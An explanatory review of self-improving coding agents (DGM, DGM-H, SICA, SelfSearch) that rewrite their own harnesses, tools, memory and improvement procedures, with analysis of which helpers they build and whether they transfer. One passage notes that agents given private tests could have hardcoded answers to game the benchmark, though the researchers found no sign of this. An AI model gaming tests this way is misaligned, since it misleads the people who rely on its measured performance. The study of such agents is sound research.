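# Do self-improving coding agents build reusable tools that carry over to new tasks?

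## What is a self-improving coding agent, and what counts as a reusable tool?

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and repair software, and that also rewrites its own source code to get better at this work. Most such agents leave the language model unchanged and edit the code around it, including the model's instructions, the tools it can call, the notes it can look up, and the order of steps. Some of these changes resemble things a human programmer might build, such as a better file viewer or a log of past test scores. It is less clear whether such tools help on new tasks or only suit the tests the researchers used.

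### Model, harness and tool call

A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on a great deal of data, that can serve many purposes. The models discussed here take in text and produce text. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A model alone cannot open a file or run a test, so developers wrap it in code that organises the calls to it and gives it tools, as Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. This code is the harness, which many papers call the scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness. They split the harness into Σ = (p, m, T, g), which stands for prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and scheduling.

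The model and the harness interact through tool calls. The harness sends the model a text that contains the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a file viewer and the path of a file. The harness runs the viewer, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. The model learns about the task only through this text, called the context, which has limited room and costs money to process. A tool that returns too much output therefore uses up that room and adds to the cost.

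The same model can do much better or worse depending on its harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built and tested a self-improving system called the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It began with an agent that solved 20.0% of a set of programming tasks and produced one that solved 50.0% using the same model.

### One change, followed through the loop

The DGM's first agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and edits files, but only whole files. For example, to fix a bug in a 40-line function with the file tool, the model might have to read a 3,000-line file into its context and then write the whole file out again.

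After a round of tests, the agent reads the logs of its own attempts and proposes one feature to build next. Here the obvious proposal is a viewer that takes a first and a last line number. The agent then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, except that the repository it edits is its own. It adds two parameters to the viewing function, makes the function return only the lines between them, and updates the tool's description, which is the model's only source of information about the new parameters. The edited copy is a new agent, which the DGM first tests on ten tasks to see whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, the DGM tests it on more.

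The DGM developed line-range viewing and editing by exact string replacement. Robeyns and colleagues' agent, SICA, could at first only overwrite files, but soon wrote itself what it called "smart" editing tools, based on line ranges and on diffs (lists of changed lines). In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran two lineages side by side, each a chain of agents in which every agent edits its successor. Line-range viewing appeared in the second generation of one and the third generation of the other. Yang and colleagues derived their starting agent from the DGM's published code, so it had a similar gap to fill, which makes the shared result less of a coincidence. The shell tool could already print a range of lines, but the new viewer made this easier. Many of the helpers in this field are probably similar conveniences, though they may still matter a lot to a model that would otherwise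 read the whole file.

Then comes the decision to keep the new agent or drop it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey, write this step as a switch: if the system accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the agent, and otherwise the old agent stays. Real systems are messier. The DGM stores every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, low scorers included, and draws the parents of later agents from that archive. SICA lets the best agent so far make the next edit, where "best" means the highest value of

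U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300)),

with the score between 0 and 1, the cost in dollars per problem and the time in seconds. (A run that times out loses half its value.) Under this formula the line viewer could win without solving a single extra task. Cutting the cost of a problem from two dollars to one raises U by 0.025, exactly as much as a five-point rise in the success rate.

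*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls the common pattern "evaluate-and-select", meaning that task results influence which agents survive or get further effort. In SelfSearch, by contrast, each successor replaces its predecessor without any benchmark result, and the agent relies only on the records of earlier editing sessions and its own checks. In both designs, a tool's survival is weak evidence that it is useful. Evaluate-and-select scores the whole agent, so a useless tool can survive alongside a good one. In SelfSearch, a useless tool stays until a later agent decides to remove it.

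### From proof to testing

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) links the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing of 2008. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but it adopts a change only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward, taking every later self-modification into account. Nobody can supply such proofs for a working coding agent. The DGM paper notes that even the value of a plain tool depends on how a particular model learned to use tools. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Zelikman and colleagues, relied on measurement instead. It updates a program that generates other programs according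 to how well those programs perform. STOP worked on algorithmic puzzles such as 3-SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), and Robeyns and colleagues do not count it as a general coding agent. SICA and the DGM then brought testing to agents that do ordinary software work and edit their whole codebase. Their test scores cover only the tasks that somebody ran, whereas a proof would cover every case within its assumptions.

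### Code, instructions, stored lessons and weights

An agent that discovers that long files take up too much of its context can record this in several places. It can write code, in this case the line viewer, or add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to avoid opening long files. It can also store a lesson, for example that a certain project keeps its parser in a 3,000-line file, which the harness retrieves when that project comes up again. Or someone could train the model further until it avoids long files unprompted, which changes the weights. Zhou and colleagues sort the targets of such changes by depth, from assets (memory, skills, tools, context) through architecture to model parameters, and warn that deeper changes affect more decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

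Code runs whenever something calls it, while an instruction works only if the model follows it. Google researchers compared the two, according to IT之家's *只改一处代码，谷歌 AI 智能体优化 Harness 后任务成功率提升 8 倍*, a Chinese news report of November 2026. They started from a 142-line harness and scored the results on 40 tasks not used in the improvement. Editing the harness's code one module at a time, with validation, raised success from 5.0% to 40.0%. Editing a file of prompt rules lowered it to 2.5%. That is a drop from two solved tasks to one, so it is no evidence that rules do harm. The rise from two to sixteen is much harder to attribute to chance.

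When coding agents can choose what to change, though, they tend to edit prompts rather than structure. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) found a strong bias of this kind in 105 runs across five benchmarks, in which coding agents were set to improve other agents. An agent can therefore raise its score through self-improvement without gaining any new tools.

The systems discussed from here on do not change the model's weights, so their gains cannot come from a better model. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, though gains can still come from extra attempts or extra spending.

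### What counts as a meta-tool

Here, a meta-tool is a helper that an agent builds for itself and that can serve many tasks. SICA started out with a tool that summarises the results of earlier agents, but this does not qualify because SICA's human designers put it there. A throwaway script that reproduces one bug does not qualify either, since it serves only one task.

Papers use "meta-tool" and related terms differently. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026), a meta-tool is a recurring sequence of agent actions that a framework has compiled into one fixed action. *MetaAgent* (2025) uses "meta tool learning" to mean gradually learning when and how to use tools. *SoK* (2026), a paper on agent skills, reserves "meta-skills" for skills that create, modify or combine other skills, which are only part of what self-improving agents build.

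The rest of what they build serves the tasks directly. A task helper is a meta-tool for solving tasks, such as the line viewer. An improvement helper is a meta-tool for producing better agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples of improvement helpers, a persistent memory and a tracker of past performance. Ren and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between object-level skills, which act on the task, and meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own make-up.

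A coding agent's tools can serve both its tasks and its self-improvement, because its own harness is a code repository. A viewer that helps it fix a stranger's bug also helps with its next self-edit. The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* gives poetry as a counterexample, since writing better poems would not obviously improve an agent's ability to edit its code. This motivates the hyperagent, a single program containing a task agent, which solves the task, and a meta agent, which modifies agents. Both parts can be rewritten.

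### Four tests for a reusable tool

Zhou and colleagues set four conditions for calling a coding agent self-evolving. The change must affect the agent itself and not just the program under repair; it must come from the agent's own coding experience; the agent must retain it and use it later; and that use must improve later work. "Storage alone is insufficient," they write. Their conditions allow the later use to fall within the same task, however, which is too lenient for a claim about tools that carry over. That claim needs evidence of these things:

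1. The agent uses the helper again, on tasks other than the one that prompted it. Logs of tool calls can show this; a listing of the agent's source code cannot.
2. The helper improves results on held-out tasks, which the experimenters kept back during the improvement and used only for testing. Ideally they run the same agent with and without the helper, on the same budget.
3. The benefit survives in a different setting.
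4. Later improvements build on it. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cautions that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, and a run of unrelated fixes would fail this test however long it went on.

The DGM's results on the Polyglot benchmark illustrate why held-out tasks matter. Success rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the search had never used. Most of the gain was real, but it shrank from 24 points to 16.5, which is about what one would expect when a search selects an agent partly because it got lucky on those 50 tasks.

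Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. An agent may call a tool constantly without benefiting from it, or do better on new tasks because of a reworded prompt without using its tools. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that an improved agent scores higher on new tasks, that its tools get used on them, and that its skill at improving agents carries over to them. According to Zhou and colleagues, evaluation in the field still focuses largely on the outcomes of individual tasks. Those outcomes are mainly evidence about the first claim.

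### Which "elsewhere"?

A change transfers if it helps in a setting other than the one where the agent made it. The new setting can be a new task, programming language, model or domain. A line viewer should work across languages, since files in both Rust and Python have numbered lines. SICA also built a tool that uses a program's syntax tree to find where the program defines a name, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that this tool exploited the prevalence of Python in their tests. Such a tool may work very well on new Python tasks but be useless on Rust. A tool that suits the way one model works may cause another model to make mistakes. In a new domain, such as judging research papers, a line viewer may have no source files to display.

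Four coding benchmarks recur in this research:

- SWE-bench Verified presents a Python repository with a real reported issue and asks for edits, possibly across several files, that resolve it; humans have filtered the tasks for solvability, though models have probably met some of the material in training.
- SWE-bench Multilingual sets the same kind of task in other languages, eight of them in the sample that Yang and colleagues use.
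- Polyglot, which covers C++, Rust and Python among others, mostly asks for a solution written from scratch in a single file.
- Terminal-Bench, in its version 2.1, consists of 89 jobs that the agent must carry out through a command line.

Moving from one benchmark to another can thus change several things at once. SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot differ in programming languages and in the form of the task, and the DGM experiments also used different models to run the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and o3-mini on Polyglot. A gain that persists across all of these changes is better evidence of generality than a gain that persists across one. A loss would be harder to interpret, since any of the changes could have caused it.

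## What helpers do these agents build for themselves?

The task helpers these agents build mostly read, change or search files. The improvement helpers mostly keep records, such as past scores, lessons and logs of earlier edits.

### Editing, searching and trying again

The DGM and SelfSearch agents came to use exact-text replacement instead of rewriting whole files, with the model supplying a passage to find and its replacement. SICA instead edits by line range or diff. An edit by line number changes the wrong lines if an earlier edit has shifted the file, and an exact-text edit fails if the model gets a single space wrong. In the DGM experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that different ways of implementing edits to parts of a file could perform very differently.

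Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA's editing separately. They gave the agent a file from a real project, asked it to produce the next version the developers had saved, and scored how closely the two matched. The score rose from 0.82 to 0.92 in two iterations, fell back to 0.82 at the third, and then stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. The new tools probably helped, but swings this large make it hard to credit any one of them.

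SICA's main search helper was its syntax-tree tool for finding definitions. A text search for a function called "parse" returns every line containing that word, including comments and calls. A syntax tree represents the structure of the program, so the tool can find the one place that defines the function. SICA added the tool at iteration 9, and its score on a benchmark for finding definitions rose from 0.33 to 0.40, then to 0.43 two iterations later. Robeyns and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to poor test data, since some of the names belong to libraries that nobody had installed. Success on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks also rose at iteration 9, from 27% to 47%. The tool may not explain that rise, because success fell back to 27% at iteration 13, when the agent probably still had it.

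The DGM also changed how its agents go about a task. An agent writes several patches (sets of code edits) for the same problem, and another model compares them and picks the best. Other changes let later attempts take earlier ones into account. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The agent only gets this benefit if the comparing model picks the good patch, and picking at random would leave the success rate at 30%. The true gain is also smaller because attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems. Three attempts cost roughly three times as much as one.

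In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA built a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist, an independent verifier and similar components. These barely improved its score, which started at 76%. The agent often passed the question to o3-mini, a model that already reasons at length before answering. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the new components interrupted that reasoning and made the answers worse.

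### SelfSearch over ten generations

Yang and colleagues list what changed in every generation of SelfSearch. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing. The "capability" lineage had instructions to look for operations the agent lacked, and the "adaptive" lineage had instructions to get better at changing course when something goes wrong. The table gives the generation in which each helper appeared.

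| Helper | Capability lineage | Adaptive lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-text replacement | 1 | 2 |
| Line-range file viewing | 2 | 3 |
| Plan revision and recovery from failure | 3 | 1 |
| Character-range file viewing | 4 | 5 |
| General instructions loaded at startup | 5 | 4 |
| Text search with limits on output | 6 | 7 |
| Reader for records of earlier editing sessions | 7 | 6 |
| Limits on the reader's total output | 8 | 8 |
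| Filters in the reader | 9 | 10 |
| Links between tool results and the calls behind them | 10 | 8–9 |

Character-range viewing is useful when a single line has thousands of characters, as is common in machine-written logs. The limits on text search help in a similar way, because a common word can match thousands of lines. The log reader is an improvement helper that opens the log of one editing session and returns selected parts. The log contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The last three rows are all refinements of this reader, so from generation 8 onwards the agents were mostly improving a tool for studying their own history.

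The two agents did not always arrive independently at the ideas that appear in both columns. Each agent could read both lineages' records from the previous generation, and in generation 7 each lineage copied the other's latest tool.

A second run, with DeepSeek V4 Pro doing the editing, is better evidence of convergence because it shared no records with the first. It also produced exact-text replacement, line-range viewing and text search, all in the first generation. The runs then diverged. In the second, the agents made the shell tool report whether a command had succeeded and show the start and end of long output. They also limited directory listings, and later made edits preserve tabs and line endings. They never built a reader for editing records or a character-range viewer.

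The prompts may explain part of this difference. Yang and colleagues asked the GPT agents to become better at improving agents, while they asked the DeepSeek agents mainly to become better at solving tasks and told them to put ordinary tasks first. The runs also used different models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording.

### The PerformanceTracker

The DGM-H, the version of the DGM that Zhang and colleagues built from hyperagents, produced the widest range of improvement helpers. In its main runs outside coding, it worked on two tasks at once. It predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and it wrote reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn to walk. The first meta agent was given only the location of its code, the location of past results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction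 to modify any part of the code.

During the search, the DGM-H wrote a Python class called PerformanceTracker. The class has four main parts:

- The setup step takes the path of a file and loads any history already in it. Since the scores are on disk, they outlast the program that recorded them.
- `record_generation` takes a generation number, a domain, a score and optional notes. It adds the current time, appends the result to the history as one entry and saves the file.
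- `get_improvement_trend` takes an optional domain and a window *w*, which is five by default. If the caller names a domain, the function drops the entries from all others. If fewer than 2*w* entries remain, it returns no value. Otherwise it returns the mean of the last *w* scores minus the mean of the *w* scores before them.
- `get_statistics` returns the number of entries, the best, worst and average scores, and the trend.

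For example, suppose the history for paper review holds ten scores. The first five are 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.44 and 0.47, with a mean of 0.436. The next five are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.58, with a mean of 0.536. The trend is the difference between the two means, 0.100, so recent agents score higher on average. With only nine scores, the function would have returned nothing.

Averaging makes sense because individual scores are noisy. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 100 papers, has a standard error of about 5 points, so a step from 0.40 to 0.42 means little. If the errors are independent, the difference between two five-score averages has a standard error of about 3 points, so a trend of 0.100, or 10 points, is probably real.

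The drawback is that the trend reacts slowly. If the last score were 0.10 instead of 0.58, the recent mean would be 0.440 and the trend would still be positive, at 0.004, even though the newest agent's score had collapsed. The function also takes entries in the order the agent recorded them. The DGM-H picks parents from anywhere in its archive, so neighbouring entries can come from different branches. In that case, a rising trend describes the whole search, not any one lineage.

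### The memory file

Numbers can show that an agent got worse but not why, so the DGM-H wrote a second helper, the MemoryTool. It saves named pieces of text to a file, along with the time, and later agents can list the names and retrieve the text. What the agents chose to write down matters more than the code, which is very simple.

Zhang and colleagues published three entries, all from the early hours of 7 January 2026. They concern a run of paper-review agents that were first too harsh and then far too lenient. The table combines figures from these entries and the agent's other notes.

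| Generation | Accuracy | Share of papers it accepted | Correct on accepted papers | Correct on rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

These figures are consistent only if the conferences accepted about half of the papers. An agent that accepted every paper would then score about 50%, and generation 66 scored barely higher.

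In the first entry, from 00:43, the agent noted that generation 55 had the best accuracy but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced. It proposed combining generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance. In the second entry, from 01:03, it attributed generation 66's poor result to an over-correction in the changes made at generation 65. Three minutes later, the agent stored a plan to repair this with a new prompt that would give specific grounds for rejection, set decision thresholds, and reject borderline papers by default. It aimed for 62–64% accuracy and a 55–65% rejection rate. In a separate notes file, it blamed the leniency on phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair".

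Only some of this reasoning is well supported. An acceptance rate of 94% is an obvious fault, and stricter rules are a sensible response. But the agent was guessing that certain phrases caused the fault, since it hadn't tested them one at a time. The ranking of generation 55 above generation 64 rests on a gap of two percentage points, which is well within the noise for a sample of about 100 papers.

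The notes also contain a mistake. In one summary, the agent lists 53% as generation 64's *rejection* rate, but the other figures show that it was the acceptance rate. A later agent that trusts the summary would think generation 64 leaned towards rejecting papers, when it leaned slightly towards accepting them.

### Other improvement helpers in the DGM-H

Before each round of edits, another helper reads up to ten result files, counts the successes and failures, and collects error messages. It puts this summary into the meta agent's instructions. The starting meta agent knew where the files were and could have opened them itself, but the helper ensures that the meta agent gets this information every round.

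A bias detector tracks how often the paper-review agent gives each answer and raises a warning when one answer dominates. In one case the agent accepted 99% of papers, and its accuracy was 49%. After the warning and a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. This is the most convincing of the published examples because it links a helper to a specific fault and to a better score afterwards. A comparison run without the detector would make it stronger.

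Zhang and colleagues also describe a helper for planning around the remaining budget. It advises the meta agent to consider fundamental changes when more than five iterations remain, to refine what exists when three to five remain, and to make critical fixes and tune cautiously when fewer than three remain. They see this as balancing early exploration against later consolidation. The thresholds are crude, though, since in a run of 100 iterations the advice would stay the same until only five were left.

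The DGM-H also wrote a small library of prompt templates, with versions for step-by-step, concise and detailed answers. This makes prompts easier to maintain and vary. It is unclear whether the library made any agent better.

### How general are the helpers?

Line-range viewing and bounded search work on almost any text file, whereas SICA's symbol locator suits Python. The reader for editing records depends on how SelfSearch stores those records. The documentation the DGM-H wrote for its robot simulator is narrower still. It lists the variables a reward function may use, which stopped agents from inventing them. This was one of the most useful changes in that domain, but it would be useless for almost anything else.

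The PerformanceTracker would work in any domain that produces a score, while the bias detector needs tasks with a fixed set of answers. The MemoryTool can store anything, but a note that generation 55 was too harsh on papers won't help an agent that grades mathematics. If the memory helps such an agent at all, it's probably through the practice of keeping notes or through broad lessons such as "explicit criteria work better than subjective guidance". Zhang and colleagues do credit tracking and memory for the DGM-H's later success at grading mathematics, but their evidence is qualitative.

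People also asked for some of this generality. The DGM's proposal prompt tells the model to prefer tools "usable across any repository" over fixes for a single issue, and the SelfSearch prompts call for reusable capabilities. The DGM-H's starting instruction contains no such request, so its general helpers are better evidence that agents build them unprompted.

### Common needs or remembered designs?

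In 2024, John Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent, a coding agent whose human designers paid special attention to its agent–computer interface, meaning the commands the model can use and the form in which it sees the results. The SelfSearch team points out that its own agents' line-range viewing, exact-text replacement and bounded search resemble such designs.

One explanation is that people and agents build similar tools because they face the same problems, such as fitting long files into a limited context. The other is that the models reproduce designs, such as a good file viewer, from their training data. That data probably includes SWE-agent, its successors and many discussions of them, which were public before the SelfSearch models came out.

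Similar helpers would be evidence of common needs if the systems that built them were independent, but most of the systems aren't. The DGM and SICA both used the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their editing. SelfSearch started from the DGM's published code and used models from 2026, which may have been trained on descriptions of the DGM's improvements. The DGM-H doesn't count as another case because its designers gave it an editor that already supported line ranges and exact-text replacement.

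The details of a helper are more informative than its purpose. Agents that share only a need should build tools that do the same job in different ways, so agreement on details that could easily have been different suggests a shared memory.

There is a good example of the second pattern. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the DGM-H rewrite the rule that chooses which agents become parents, starting from random choice. A good rule favours agents with high scores but also gives neglected ones a chance. In all five runs, within the first few iterations, the DGM-H wrote a version of the upper confidence bound, a well-known method from work on choosing between uncertain options that Auer and colleagues analysed in 2002. It adds to each agent's score a bonus of

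*c* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)),

where *n* is the number of children the agent has, *N* is the total number of children and *c* sets the size of the bonus. With 20 children in total and *c* = 1, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74 and an agent with four gets 0.78. Many other formulas would do this job. The researchers' own rule, for instance, multiplies a transformed score by 1/(1 + *n*). Five runs are very unlikely to arrive at the same square root and logarithm from need alone, so the model was almost certainly recalling a textbook method.

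Other helpers fit the first explanation better. SelfSearch's DeepSeek agents fixed a clash between temporary files that one of their own earlier changes had caused. They also changed their search tool to show the text around a match, after an earlier version had cut the match out of long lines. The techniques are ordinary, but the agents could not have learned that they had these bugs by remembering an existing design.

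Most likely, problems in the logs determine what an agent works on and the model's training supplies most of the solutions. The evidence can't show how much each contributed to the basic file tools. A fairer test would put agents in an unfamiliar environment where the best tools have no well-known counterpart.

Whether the file viewer is original matters little to someone who just wants a better coding agent, but it matters more for predicting how far self-improvement can go. An agent that mainly recalls known designs may catch up with human engineers without getting far past them. Robeyns and colleagues report that getting SICA to produce truly novel and feasible ideas was a key difficulty, and that early ideas, such as caching open files, tended to recur as variations. In the parent-selection experiment, the DGM-H's own rules led to an average test score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for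 random choice and 0.532 for Zhang and colleagues' handwritten rule. With only five runs of each, none of these differences is statistically significant.

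## How do the helpers arise if nobody designs them?

People wrote the procedures that lead agents to build the helpers, but not the helpers themselves. The DGM, the DGM-H and SelfSearch differ mainly in what an agent sees before it edits itself and how much instruction it gets about what to build.

### The DGM's handwritten diagnosis

Each round of the DGM begins by drawing a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then works out what the parent should improve. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available to them. The model receives the parent's source code and the record of a task that the parent failed. This record contains the issue, the log of the attempt, the patch that the parent submitted, the benchmark's private tests and the results of those tests.

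The o1 model then fills in a form with five fields. It summarises the attempt, lists possible improvements to the agent, chooses one, suggests how to implement it, and writes it up as an issue like those users file against a software project. The DGM passes only the last two fields to the parent, which carries out the request on its own code.

The prompt behind this form includes engineering advice to make tools general, to avoid workflows that force the model to use a particular tool, and preferably to change an existing tool rather than add a new one. This last preference may explain why the DGM's best-known tool improvements are changes to its editor.

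The starting tools also contain a strong hint about line-range viewing. The first editor's description ends with "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported", which o1 could presumably read along with the rest of the code. The shell tool's description recommends a command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. A person had therefore written down both the limitation and a workaround before the DGM came up with line-range viewing.

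Because o1 is given the private tests, an agent could raise its score by building the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. The improved agents also did better on tasks that the search never used, which memorised answers could not explain.

On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent that passes the ten-task check attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of all 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it gets another 140. The first check removes many agents, since only 51.3% of those the DGM generated in this experiment could still edit code after self-modification. The procedure therefore depends on discarding bad edits as well as proposing good ones.

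### One sentence instead of a diagnosis

A DGM agent can write itself a better editor, but it cannot change how o1 selects what to build next. The DGM-H removes this restriction by dropping the o1 step and the form. Its first meta agent gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the locations and iteration count described earlier.

A round then goes like this:

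1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program. It decides for itself whether to open the old results, which failures matter, and whether to change the task agent, its own code or both.
3. The system tests the task agent in the edited copy.
4. If the copy compiles, it joins the archive with its score. If the system later draws it as a parent, its own edited meta agent does the editing.

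This order of events affects how improvement helpers survive. Suppose a meta agent gives its copy a function that counts the errors in old result files. The function doesn't raise the copy's score at reviewing papers, because the task agent never calls it. It can only help once the copy becomes a parent and uses it to make better agents. Those agents inherit the function and score well, so it spreads. An improvement helper therefore takes at least one generation longer to raise scores than a task helper, which can raise the score of the first agent that has it. Until then, whether the copy is chosen as a parent depends on its other merits or on chance.

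Some of the DGM-H's helpers replace things that people had written for the DGM. For example, the helper that summarises result files does part of the diagnosis that o1 did in the DGM. The DGM-H built it although nobody had asked for such a helper, but the model may well have already learned that reading the error messages is a good way to start.

When a run covers two domains, nobody tells the meta agent which one to work on. The system averages an agent's scores across the domains when it chooses parents. An agent that improves at designing rewards for the robot can therefore become a parent even if its paper reviews stay the same, and its descendants may use its tools in both domains.

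### Which agent gets edited next

The DGM-H chooses parents by chance, with probabilities that depend on each agent's score and on how many children it already has. For an agent with score α and *n* children that compiled, Zhang and colleagues calculate a weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *m* is the mean of the three highest scores in the archive. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when α = *m*. The number 10 sets its steepness. The second factor halves the weight after one child and cuts it to a quarter after three. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities.

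Take an archive of four agents with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The top three average 0.5, so *m* = 0.5.

| Agent | Score | Children | Sigmoid | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

Agent B is almost three times as likely to become the parent as agent A, although A has the better score. If none of the four agents had any children, A would be the most likely parent, with a probability of 0.48 compared with 0.33 for B. Agent D still has a small chance of being chosen, so a useful tool in a poor agent can still be passed on.

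The DGM uses almost the same formula but fixes *m* at 0.5 and leaves out agents with perfect scores. With *m* at 0.5, strong agents get nearly equal weights, so an agent scoring 0.9 gets only 1.03 times the weight of one scoring 0.8. With *m* at 0.85, the ratio is 1.65. The moving midpoint probably matters more for the DGM-H because the DGM-H works in several domains, and typical scores can differ a lot between them.

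Some evidence suggests that self-improvement works better when the search also builds on weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues tried a greedy version of the DGM that always edits the best agent so far, as SICA does. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the normal DGM. A version that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0% and 14.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A greedy search would have abandoned both. Repeat runs on this benchmark are scarce because each costs about $22,000. On Polyglot, which is much cheaper, three runs of the normal DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the eight-point gap between the normal and greedy versions is unlikely to be pure noise.

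### Does an editable meta agent help?

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the DGM-H by removing them one at a time. They ran each version five times for 100 iterations on reviewing papers and writing reward functions for robots together, then tested the best agents on held-out tasks. The paper-review test used 100 new papers. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward, but in the robot test they had to write one that gets the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

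The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
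| DGM with a diagnosis adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Accuracy on paper review is 0.710 when the meta agent is editable and 0.0 when it isn't, but much of that gap comes from whether the output format was fixed. The starting agent scores zero because it doesn't give its answer in the required format, not because the model can't judge papers. Random guesses in the right format would score about 50%.

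The format problem also affects the robot results. The system first tests each agent on ten papers and three attempts at a reward function. If the agent gets every paper wrong, or if every reward function fails, the system skips the remaining tests in both domains and scores them as zero. An agent that writes good reward functions but can't produce a readable "accept" or "reject" will therefore look much worse than it is.

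Still, a fixed meta agent surprisingly failed, in most runs, to solve a formatting problem in 100 iterations, even though it used the same model as the full system, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and could open the same result files. A programmer reading those files would probably fix the problem within minutes. Most likely, the meta agent often made general changes without finding out why the scores were zero. If so, helpers that show it error messages would make a large difference. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it freezes the whole meta agent rather than individual helpers.

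The comparison with the hand-adapted DGM is more informative, since both systems got past the format problem. Zhang and colleagues adapted the DGM by rewriting its diagnosis prompt so that the model that replaced o1 for diagnosis would look at the task agent and its results in the new domains. The full DGM-H had higher medians in both domains, but the differences were not statistically significant. An improvement procedure that started from one sentence therefore did about as well as one that people had adapted to the new domains.

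A reward function based only on height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348, exactly the median for the hand-adapted DGM. To do better, the robot must crouch and then jump, so the reward function has to encourage a movement that temporarily lowers the score. Although the difference in score is small, the DGM-H's agents almost always found such a function, while those of the hand-adapted DGM often produced one that only made the robot stand tall.

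Zhang and colleagues report that the full DGM-H beat the version with a fixed meta agent, the version without an archive and the original DGM in both domains, with p below 0.05. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. If each run counts as one observation, there are only five pairs, and an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so they must have used a one-sided or approximate version. The full system's advantage over these versions looks real, but five runs is a small sample.

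Dropping the handwritten diagnosis doesn't seem to hurt coding performance much either. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM-H rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the DGM. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the DGM-H started with a better editor.

### SelfSearch: learning from earlier edits

The DGM and the DGM-H both show their agents how they did on tasks. SelfSearch shows its agents only how earlier agents edited themselves.

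In each generation, an agent's working environment contains a read-only copy of the running program, an editable copy that will become its successor, and the records of the previous generation's two editing sessions. An index file links to summaries, code changes and full logs. Yang and colleagues instruct the agent to find the most important limitation shown in the records, make one coherent change to address it, and check the result. The software that hosts the search then checks that the successor loads and runs. If it does, it replaces the running program, whether or not it is better.

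Because the first generation had no earlier sessions to study, Yang and colleagues let the starting agent edit itself once under each of the two search directions. They kept the records of these sessions and threw the edited programs away, so both lineages began with the same code and the same two records.

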